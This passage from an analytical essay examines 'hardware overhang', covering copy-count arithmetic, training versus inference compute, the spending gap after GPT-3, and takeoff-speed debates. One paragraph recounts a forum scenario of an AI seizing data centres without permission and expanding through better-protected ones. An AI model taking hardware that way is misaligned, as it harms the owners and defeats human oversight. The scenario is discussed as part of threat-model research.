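Chip makers also have to guess, and they can't adjust their product after they have sold it. Moravec describes how buyers used to correct such guesses. Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984 with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte of memory. It seemed fast but could run only small programs. Apple raised the memory to four megabytes in later models but kept the same speed, so programs that filled the memory ran intolerably slowly. The best balance between speed and memory depended on programs that nobody had written yet when Apple chose the processor.

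Google has faced the problem repeatedly with its TPUs (tensor processing units), chips for running and training neural networks. It designed and installed the first one in only 15 months, and its data centres began using it in 2015. The chip calculated only with whole numbers, which suited many trained networks but not all. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), by Norman Jouppi and other Google engineers, explains how such experiences influenced a later chip. The engineers gave that chip floating-point arithmetic as well, because converting a network to whole numbers can reduce its quality and delay its release.

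Jouppi and colleagues report that the memory and computation needed by Google's networks grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a chip takes two years to develop and stays in use for three, the networks it runs at the end of its life will need 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times as much as those its designers could measure at the start. They therefore recommend leaving room for growth, which means deliberately including capacity that current models cannot use.

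Spare capacity does not help if the kind of network changes. Two years after Google published BERT, models of that type made up more than a quarter of the work on the TPUs it used to run trained networks. BERT is a transformer, so most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which TPUs already did well. Google's designers had not foreseen BERT, but they had guessed the type of calculation correctly.

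The hard-wired chips that Wright and colleagues propose would remove this uncertainty, because the designers would know which model each chip had to run. But if each chip took the usual two or three years to develop, its model would be out of date before the chip went on sale.

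## What "hardware overhang" means, and how to measure one

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation where the world already has enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI when someone writes the software for it. It adds that powerful AI systems would then probably become numerous almost as soon as the first one existed. If instead the hardware is still expensive when the software is written, the first systems are expensive and stay rare.

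The term is at least as old as 2012. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that computers kept getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence proved very hard to find. Whoever found them would then have a "computing overhang", a huge amount of cheap computing power on which to run AIs. Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* dates the preprint to March 2012, and by October the forum LessWrong had an entry on the term, *Computing Overhang*. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had already argued in 2010 that progress could be sudden if the software came late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing the speed of the "takeoff", his term for AI's passage from roughly human level to far beyond it.

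### Counting the copies

The size of an overhang is a ratio:

number of copies = available hardware / hardware one copy needs.

If 10²⁰ FLOP/s is available and each copy needs 10¹⁵, dividing the first number by the second shows that 100,000 copies can run at once. A result below 1 means that the software exists but there isn't yet enough hardware to run one copy. Chips can run out of memory before they run out of arithmetic capacity, so we also divide the available memory by the memory each copy needs, and the lower of the two results is the number of copies that can run.

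Nobody can calculate this ratio until the program exists, but a common usage of the term leaves out the software. The LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) describes asking some friends what the term meant. Their most common answer was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The post argues that this definition is useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods.

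Before the program exists, we can try a range of guesses for how much computing power each copy would need. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power in May 2026 equaled about 20 million H100s. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 30% of that rating the total is 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If a copy needed between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's range for the brain, the world could run between 60,000 and 600 million copies.

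Memory could greatly reduce the number of copies. Twenty million H100s hold 1.6 × 10¹⁸ bytes, enough for only 16,000 copies if each needed its own 100 terabytes, Moravec's figure. Copies of current language models share one set of parameters, so each needs far less memory. If each copy kept learning separately on the job, as people do, the copies might not be able to share so much.

It is also unclear which hardware counts as available. AI Impacts includes any hardware that could be diverted to the new software, even if it is already in use. This matters in 2026 because few AI chips are idle. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the price of renting a four-year-old H100, which used to fall as the chip aged, has begun to rise sharply because customers want every available chip. The owners of a new AI would have to outbid these customers. They could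 probably do so if each copy of the AI did the work of a skilled employee, but they would get the chips gradually and at rising prices.

### Four meanings of one term

*Taboo “compute overhang”* says that researchers have no agreed definition of the term and often misunderstand one another. If a single definition is needed, it suggests that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar definition and measures the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the largest run so far took 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer could do one of 10²⁸ FLOP at short notice, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. One reader of *Taboo “compute overhang”* listed seven things they used the term for, including the chance that a few hackers in a garage make a breakthrough and the chance that controls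 on computing power would work.

Most uses of the term refer to one of four surpluses.

| What is in surplus | How to measure it | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that could run a new AI | Available hardware / hardware one copy needs | Somebody finds the software |
| Money that developers could spend on training | Largest run they could pay for / largest run so far | Investors become convinced that it is worth it |
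| Hardware that accumulates while a pause holds training back | Largest run possible after the pause / largest run before it | The pause ends |
| Software improvements that nobody has made yet | Compute needed now / compute needed with better software | Researchers find the improvements |

The hardware-overhang argument is about the first surplus. The definitions can give opposite answers about whether there is an overhang. Suppose a developer uses all the money it can raise and all the chips it can get to train the first human-level AI. Nobody could have done a larger run, so there is no overhang by the definition proposed in *Taboo “compute overhang”*. But after training, the same chips may be able to run millions of copies of the AI, which is a very large overhang by AI Impacts' definition. GPT-3 was the reverse case in 2020. Several companies could have paid for a training run a hundred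 times as large, but no number of copies of GPT-3 would have amounted to human-level AI.

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives the fourth meaning, a situation in which new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier algorithms did. Its example comes from a 2010 report by advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times as fast at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. So the computers of 1988 could have solved the problem far faster with better algorithms. But the gain from algorithms averages about one doubling a year, and the two end points don't show whether any of it came suddenly.

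A software improvement creates an overhang of the first kind if it arrives in one large step. If a new algorithm cuts the hardware each copy needs to a thousandth, the world can immediately run a thousand times as many copies. One reader of *Taboo "compute overhang"* wanted a separate term for improvements that come after the first human-level AI. This "post-AGI" overhang (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth) would be the difference between the intelligence people first get from a given amount of compute and what AI systems could get from the same compute by rewriting their own software. Because this is a difference in ability, a ratio of two amounts of hardware cannot measure it.

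### What a training run leaves behind

Developers create an overhang of the first kind whenever they train a large model, because training takes so much more hardware than running one copy. The following numbers are illustrative. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, uses on average

5 × 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶) = 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

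Suppose the finished model uses a trillion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, and writes ten tokens a second. One copy then needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the machines that trained it could run

5.8 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹³) = 2.9 million copies.

This assumes the chips are as efficient at generating text as they were in training. At a tenth of that efficiency, the number drops to 290,000.

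The result comes from the way these models learn. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and running takes two. If *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *T* the length of the training run in seconds and *r* the number of tokens a copy writes per second, then

number of copies = 6*ND* / (*T* × 2*Nr*) = 3*D* / (*Tr*).

The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger network takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run. In the example, *D* is about 83 trillion tokens. One copy writing ten tokens a second would produce 86 million tokens in 100 days, roughly a millionth as many. To train on that much text in 100 days, the developer needs enough chips to process a huge number of passages in parallel, and those chips still exist when training ends.

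An AI that learned from as little experience as a person does would leave a much smaller overhang. Byrnes compared AI training with the twenty years it takes to raise an engineer. Fitting those twenty years into 100 days means learning at 73 times human speed. If each token still took three times as much computation in training as in use, the training machines could afterwards run only about 220 copies at human speed. A much larger overhang could come only from data centres built for other purposes.

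With current methods, the number of copies tends to grow as networks get larger, because developers usually train larger networks on more text. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gave the rule that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The same reader estimated that GPT-4 probably trained on about 10,000 GPUs and could run on about eight.

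In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) did a similar calculation for a real model. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 GPUs. Each GPU can generate about 2,000 tokens per second with this model when serving many users at once. At 40 tokens per second per copy, one GPU can run 50 copies, and the whole cluster can run 1.2 million. Devrandom expects that an AGI built in a similar way could also run as millions of copies on its training cluster.

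In the discussion of devrandom's post, one reader objected that chips would run out of memory long before they ran out of arithmetic capacity. Copies can share the parameters, but each needs its own record of what it has read and written. If human-level AI needed 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's record took 1% as much memory as the parameters, a million copies would need about ten million GPUs. Another reader estimated from AI companies' prices that chips are only three to ten times less efficient at writing tokens than at reading them. The first reader replied that these prices reflect an average over many requests, most of which may need little memory.

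Memory would also limit what the copies in the illustrative example could do. A developer would need about 190,000 H100s, running at 30% of their rated speed, to train the model in 100 days. Together, those chips have about 15 million gigabytes of memory, or roughly 5 gigabytes for each of the 2.9 million copies. That would hold about 75,000 tokens for a model that stored 70 kilobytes per token, like DeepSeek's V3, but only about 10,000 for one that stored 516 kilobytes, like Llama 3.1 405B. The parameters would also take up memory, so the actual limits would be lower. The 2.9 million copies could therefore handle short tasks, but not jobs that require each one to remember weeks of work.

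### Reasoning uses up the surplus

Since 2024, developers have let models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which increases the computation per answer. Suppose the model in the example writes 100 tokens of reasoning for each token of answer. To deliver ten answer tokens per second, each copy would have to write about 1,000 tokens per second, and the training machines could support only 29,000 copies, or 2,900 at a tenth of the efficiency. A GPU can hardly write one stream of text that fast, so in practice each answer would take longer, but the cluster would still produce only a hundredth as many answers as it would without the reasoning.

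The owner of a cluster can therefore run many copies that answer quickly or fewer that reason for longer. If the model reaches human level only with long reasoning, the overhang should be measured by the smaller number of copies. In that case, developers have already used part of the surplus hardware to make each copy more capable, and less remains for a later jump.

Long jobs also require a model to read a lot. A reader discussing devrandom's post calculated the cost of using GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, as a programmer with its full memory of 128,000 tokens. Writing 1,000 tokens of useful code cost about $0.03, but reading the necessary information about the job cost about $1.25. The reader thought this was about what a human programmer would cost for the same output. Computing has become much cheaper since then, but people have also given AI agents far more to do. According to Second Thoughts,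 one request can now keep an agent working for hours, and a software engineer with several agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

### Money that nobody had spent

Moravec described the second kind of surplus long before it had a name. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to exceed it within ten years. But he thought AI would have to wait until the same computing power became cheap, in the 2020s. He told Hanson that most of the few supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons at national laboratories or to break codes at the National Security Agency. He was therefore predicting ten years or more in which sufficient hardware would exist but AI researchers would not get it.

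His reasoning depended on his threshold of about $1,000 for a human-like machine, which Grace (2015) found hard to understand. His own figure for a researcher was $100,000 a year, so a machine that could do a researcher's job would be worth buying for far more than $1,000. If the price of computing halves every year, it takes between six and seven years to fall from $100,000 to $1,000, so this threshold alone delayed his forecast by several years. An expensive computer is also much easier to justify if one training run can supply any number of copies, as he expected for robots. He did tell Hanson, however, that Microsoft or another company might one day give its AI researchers far more computing power.

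OpenAI's GPT-3 made the unspent money much more obvious. In July 2020, shortly after its release, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones asked *Are we in an AI overhang?* He defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Any of them could afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times as large, and Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt projects of that size at companies like Google and Facebook within months.

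Jones also considered what might prevent this. A model a thousand times as large as GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but he thought existing books alone contained more. It would have to run on 500,000 linked chips instead of 500, which might take longer than a few months to organise. The chips for GPT-3 had cost about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase at once could exhaust the supply. Running the larger model would cost about $2 per page, compared with 0.2 cents for GPT-3, which he still considered cheap. He concluded that an increase of 100 to 1,000 times was plausible in the very near term.

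Nine months later, nobody had announced a training run anywhere near a hundred times the size of GPT-3's, and Jones admitted that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had turned out to be much harder than he expected. In the discussion of his post, the writer Gwern Branwen had blamed a lack of conviction. Branwen thought that Google's researchers did not believe enlarging a simple network would be enough, and that DeepMind, Google's sister company, expected to recreate the brain one part at a time. He credited Moravec with foreseeing that AI researchers would not get supercomputers until they had shown that AI worked on cheap machines, as happened with AlexNet on two gaming cards.

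Jones was right about how much training compute could grow, but developers increased it more slowly than Jones predicted. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, training compute takes almost three years to increase a hundredfold and a little over four to increase a thousandfold. Grok 4, released in 2025, was trained with an estimated 1,600 or so times the compute used for GPT-3, which was 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Even a developer with unlimited money might have needed some of that time. *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

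This history is evidence that people don't always use a surplus as soon as they can. It is weaker evidence about human-level AI, because investors would find such an AI far more persuasive than GPT-3, and its owner could run more copies without first building a new cluster. Jones's larger models, by contrast, required companies to buy hundreds of thousands of chips and learn to train on them.

After ChatGPT convinced investors, they quickly funded more AI hardware. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Second Thoughts explains that manufacturers were already making nearly 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and that chip factories can easily switch to new designs. It also says that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Those two claims are inconsistent, because doubling every seven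 months would have produced only about 170-fold growth by May 2026.

Jones's three companies spent about $60 billion a year on buildings and equipment of every kind. Epoch AI estimates that annual investment in AI computing had reached hundreds of billions of dollars by 2026. Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, compared with about $15 million for GPT-3. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that several leading developers feared they had not secured enough chips, electricity or data centres. A few months earlier, the common fear had been that they were building too much.

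Some of the spending overhang remains. As of May 2026, the leading developers still used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly increase their share over the next few years. After that, it expects that growth at the same pace would require transforming the economy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that investors could in theory pay for an increase of several orders of magnitude, but because returns are uncertain, they will check what each generation of AI earns before funding the next. Larger projects also take longer to build. Second Thoughts cites a common forecast that AI will take up most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030. After that, extra money could increase the supply only as fast as manufacturers built new factories.

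## The argument that a late software breakthrough would be sudden

In October 2010 Sandberg and Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, gave a talk in Munich about what would happen if software, not hardware, held AI back. They started from a more optimistic argument that Moravec and others had made. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, summarise it in two steps. Within several decades, hardware with more processing power than the brain will be cheap. Programmers will then probably write human-level software within another two decades, so human-level AI should arrive before 2060. ("Singularity" is their word for the upheaval that would follow once AI overtook people and began to improve itself.)

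Shulman and Sandberg doubted the second step. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of the talk, notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Faster hardware had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and a few other fields, but better software often brought larger jumps. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress in AI still required a series of rare insights. Each experiment takes time, and researchers often need its result before they can design the next one, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

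If they are right, hardware will keep improving while the insights are missing. Their argument has five premises:

1. Computing hardware keeps growing.
2. Human-level AI depends on rare insights, which come slowly however many people and computers work on the problem.
3. If the insights come late, the finished software needs far less hardware than the world has by then.
4. The owners of the software can quickly turn the spare hardware over to it.
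5. An AI with more hardware has more effective intelligence, because it can run faster, think more powerfully or work as a larger number of copies.

The conclusion is that AI could go from human level to far beyond it very quickly. Sandberg does not state the fourth premise, but relies on it when he says the owners could run many copies immediately.

Progress would be more gradual if researchers found the insights before hardware was plentiful. The first human-level AI would then need about as much hardware as its makers could afford, perhaps a leading supercomputer or all of Google's servers, leaving little for a second copy. At first, the total intelligence of such AIs could grow only as fast as hardware does.

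Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive late but smoothly. People who expect AI to come late usually expect software to cause the delay, and the longer the software takes, the more hardware accumulates. But hardware could also cause the delay, either because chips stop improving or because AI requires an enormous amount of computation, as in Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. In either case, AI would use all the hardware its makers could afford when it arrived. Sandberg's conclusion therefore applies only to people who expect hardware to keep growing and to exceed what AI requires well before the software is ready.

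### How much hardware a delay adds

Suppose that available hardware first equals the requirement *R* in year 0, that it doubles every two years, and that the software arrives *D* years later. Then

overhang = (*R* × 2^(*D*/2)) / *R* = 2^(*D*/2).

The requirement cancels out, so the overhang depends only on how long the delay lasts and how fast hardware grows. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world's 8-bit AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

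| Delay in years | Overhang if hardware doubles every two years | Overhang if hardware grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 119 |
| 10 | 32 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 200 million |

Nobody would notice year 0 when it came, because nobody knows *R* until the software exists. If hardware doubles every two years, two people whose estimates of *R* differ by a factor of 1,000 will disagree by about twenty years about when the overhang began.

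If the software had arrived in year 0, hardware growth alone would have raised the number of copies from one to 1,024 by year 20. With a twenty-year delay, the number goes from zero to 1,024 at once. The final number is the same, but people lose the years in which they could have learned to deal with two copies, then four, then eight.

Sandberg writes that after a sudden breakthrough, most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever was first would have a large advantage and a motive to cut corners on safety. He also thinks preparing would be hard, because a breakthrough after decades of disappointment would surprise most people. As one remedy, he considers speeding up brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain's structure into a computer. He expects emulation to be limited more by hardware than by insight, and so to arrive gradually.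 But if the neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, an overhang would build up for emulations too.

### Would hardware keep growing?

The assumption that hardware doubles every two years has held up well for AI chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every 18 months between 2016 and 2022, and has doubled about every 21 months since 2023.

Growth in the total amount of hardware is less certain, because it depends on who is buying. During Moravec's big freeze, general computing power doubled about every 22 months even though AI researchers had little money, because banks, laboratories, offices and households kept buying better computers. Shulman and Sandberg could reasonably expect the same in 2010, when few people bought hardware to run AI.

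AI developers now pay for much of the growth themselves. If their models stopped improving for ten years, investors would probably stop financing larger data centres, and the 2.6-fold annual growth would slow. An overhang would still build up as chips got cheaper, but it would be closer to the one in the middle column of the table. The hardware already installed would remain until it wore out.

### Which side 2026 resembles

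In 2026 chips are scarce, and the largest developers buy nearly every one they can get. This looks like the hardware-limited case, in which an AI arrives as soon as its makers can afford the machines. Developers would be unlikely to spend so much on chips if they thought they lacked only an idea. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out that better AI performance requires exponential growth in both investment and the research workforce, and expects bottlenecks from around 2030.

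Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call AI research "on the runway" when the main theoretical problems are solved, so that a huge engineering project could build human-level AI within a few years. They proposed that outsiders could use spending to judge whether research had reached this point. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US economic output at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year. Levin and Maas inferred that the people best placed to know did not believe such a project could build human-level AI.

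Levin and Maas thought that spending on this scale would be beyond private companies. Six years later, annual investment in AI computing has reached hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it private. By their test, developers now believe they are on the runway. But the test measures what investors and developers believe, and they may be wrong. Levin and Maas mention a US military research programme that spent about $100 million a year on AI from 1983 to 1993 because its managers had misjudged how close they were to their goal. Some of today's investment also pays for serving existing customers, which would make sense even if human-level AI were far away.

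A shortage of chips for current models also doesn't rule out a surplus for a different design. Nearly all of the world's AI chips, equal to about 20 million H100s, are in use today. But if somebody found a design that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, those chips could run six million copies, memory permitting. If hardware doubled every two years, software would have to lag by 45 years to build up an overhang that large. Hardware can therefore limit language models in 2026 even if a better design is missing only because nobody has thought of it.

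Shulman and Sandberg's account of an early arrival also needs revising, because they assumed that the first human-level AI would need nearly all its makers' hardware just to run. With today's methods, training an AI takes far more hardware than running one copy, and the same machines can then run thousands or even millions of copies. Even if training the first human-level AI took all the hardware its makers could afford, they would therefore soon be able to run many copies of it.

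### Moving hardware to a new AI

A developer can redeploy hardware it already controls faster than any other hardware. If the new design runs well on GPUs, the developer can take chips away from its older models without anyone else's permission. If the design needs new code to run efficiently, writing it may take months. The developer also has to train a model with the new design, and a large training run can take 100 days. "Immediately" may therefore mean several months, unless the new design learns from far less data.

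As of May 2026, the leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Other companies, governments and researchers held the rest. A developer that uses a share *s* of the world's AI hardware can increase its supply by a factor of at most 1/*s*, even if everyone else gives up all their chips. A developer with a tenth of the hardware could therefore gain at most a factor of ten. For a large developer, an overhang of 1,000 or more would have to come mainly from the software needing little hardware, so the willingness of other owners to give up their chips matters less than it first seems.

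A university laboratory with four GPUs that discovered such a design, however, would control only one five-millionth of the world's AI hardware. To run it on more hardware, the laboratory would have to rent scarce chips, sell the idea to a larger company, or publish it. Publishing would put the design on the most hardware, since every owner could run it on chips they already had. The number of copies could then rise very quickly, but they would belong to many competing owners.

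An AI might also take hardware without permission. A contributor to the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion among researchers, described an AI that breaks into a data centre, expands into it, and uses its increased ability to break into better-protected ones. The contributor expected a sharp threshold of skill, below which an AI would be caught and shut down early and just above which it could keep going. Other participants doubted that an AI could take over a second data centre before somebody noticed it in the first. They also recalled an argument that slightly weaker systems would already have attacked the easiest targets, leaving less for the AI that crossed the threshold.

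### A slightly worse AI comes first

That last point is a special case of the main objection to sudden progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an extremely powerful one. He thinks even the worse version would transform the economy and military power almost as much, so the extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

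Christiano turns this into a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes annual growth of about 19%, compared with the roughly 3% he gives as normal. His "slow" takeoff is therefore very fast by historical standards, and he believes it implies that AI will have larger effects earlier.

The contributor to the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* who described the hacking scenario said that *Takeoff speeds* does not discuss hardware overhang, and extended the objection to cover it. The contributor argued that shortly before any AI becomes powerful by using surplus hardware, another with somewhat worse algorithms or less training data will use the same surplus to become powerful, though somewhat less so. The surplus would then already be in use when the more powerful AI arrived.

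Another participant replied that if the earlier AI comes before the crucial insight, it can't make good use of the hardware. If it comes after, it is already far ahead of every previous system, and the jump has only happened a little sooner.

The disagreement is about how much difference the last insight makes, and a little algebra shows why this matters. Let *H* be the hardware that one developer can bring together. Before the last insight, a human-level AI would need *R*₁ to run, and afterwards it needs only *R*₁/*k*. If developers build such an AI as soon as they can, the fact that nobody has built one before the insight means that *H* is less than *R*₁. So

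overhang = *H* / (*R*₁/*k*) = *k* × *H*/*R*₁ < *k*.

The overhang is always smaller than *k*, the factor by which the last insight reduces the requirement. Suppose a developer has 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the best known design needs 10²¹. If an insight reduces the requirement by a factor of 10, the developer has just enough for one copy, while a factor of 10,000 is enough for 1,000 copies.

If better software arrives in many small steps, developers will build the first human-level AI when hardware and software together are barely sufficient, and the overhang will be small no matter how long they have waited. Shulman and Sandberg's twenty-year delay produces a thousandfold overhang only if the last insight is worth more than a factor of 1,000 in hardware. In the extreme case, no amount of hardware can replace the insight, and *k* is infinite. The formula leaves out two things that would make the overhang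 larger. Developers sometimes fail to build what they could afford, as the years after GPT-3 showed, and a machine large enough to train an AI can usually run many copies of it.

Yudkowsky thinks that a single insight could be worth that much. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he disputes the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect, arguing that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. He notes that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so but produced nowhere near as much power. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the successful one. He also gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he says added little to existing AI techniques but played far better than the trend in Go programs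 suggested.

Yudkowsky's main example is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. He argues that progress can be abrupt in a quality nobody is working on, but that AI developers will work on usefulness directly and adopt every partial improvement. Yudkowsky grants that developers have different aims, but replies that the human brain is still proof that a small design change can bring ability in many fields at once. He adds that developers might come across such a change before their weaker systems have had much effect.

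Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect weaker systems to come first, so the existence of such systems can't settle the dispute. Christiano's argument requires them to be nearly as useful as the later system, while Yudkowsky's requires them to be much less useful. The language models of 2026 fit Christiano's account so far, since they are useful enough to keep almost every AI chip busy, but that doesn't rule out a design that uses the same chips much better. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

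One of Levin and Maas's three scenarios illustrates a very large *k*. The world has a large surplus of both hardware and software engineering, but human-level AI still needs one last theoretical breakthrough. The breakthrough could come from mathematics, neuroscience or computer science, and cost almost nothing to implement. It would let people combine existing systems in a new way and promptly produce human-level AI. The field would never reach the runway, because more money could not produce the missing idea, and a huge project would be unnecessary once someone had it.

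Levin and Maas would find this surprising. They compare AI with the atomic bomb, the Moon landings, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the LIGO gravitational-wave detector, all of which required large-scale engineering. The comparison is weak evidence because they chose projects famous for their size, which excludes discoveries that needed no large project. A fairer test would take a wide range of technologies and count how often they advanced suddenly.

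### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) reports such a test. The researchers collected 38 historical trends from about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of explosives. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it was worth. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

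| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| More than 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| More than 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

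The researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so the share of 12 in 38 (32%) is closer to an upper limit than to an average. A separate sample of 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities* contained 12 with big jumps. The post's rough guess is that about four of the 50 (8%) would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, and that even this is probably too high.

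Some of the ten events show how a surplus can build up before it has a visible effect. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight of 1919 this way. Until then, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. The Wrights' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, which was only six years ahead of the trend for ships, and aeroplanes kept getting faster. But they could not set a transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By the time one could, aeroplane speeds had been improving for sixteen years, and the first nonstop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's.

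This is much like a hardware overhang, with speed in place of hardware and range in place of software. It also weakens Christiano's objection a little. Slightly worse aeroplanes existed before 1919 and were useful for other purposes, but a range of 1,500 miles was useless for crossing the Atlantic. Grace adds that an observer could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. By following the speed of rockets, the observer would have known how fast they would be once they could fly that far. Nobody can make the same forecast for AI, because its hardware requirement isn't known in advance, as the range needed to cross an ocean was.

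Nuclear weapons are a closer example of a late insight. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight. Grace suggests that physicists understood such bombs were possible only after they had become well worth pursuing on a huge scale. But physicists still needed the Manhattan Project to use the insight. The jump in strength also did not mean a jump in every measure that mattered, since the bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive effect.

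AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in either. AlexNet's error rate was only a few years ahead of the trend in its competition, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a 2008 rating that was four years ahead of the trend.

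Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in a field that moves as fast as AI. The transatlantic flight equalled 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying military payloads, although it was only a few times as fast as a ship. Effective compute for training AI has recently grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a sudden thousandfold gain would equal only 2.9 years of progress, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. Reaching its ten-year threshold would take a gain of about twenty-billion-fold. The smooth records in chess and image labelling are therefore good evidence against enormous jumps in those two fields, but they provide little evidence about a jump the size of Shulman and Sandberg's twenty-year overhang.

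AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are extremely rare. It treats the question as open because many people who have studied it disagree.

Progress can also be smooth and still very fast. Open Philanthropy has published a model of takeoff in which developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging current systems, without needing the kind of missing algorithmic insight that Shulman and Sandberg describe. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* nevertheless concludes that AI could go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to all of them in less than a year.

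## Whether better AI software can be found without more hardware

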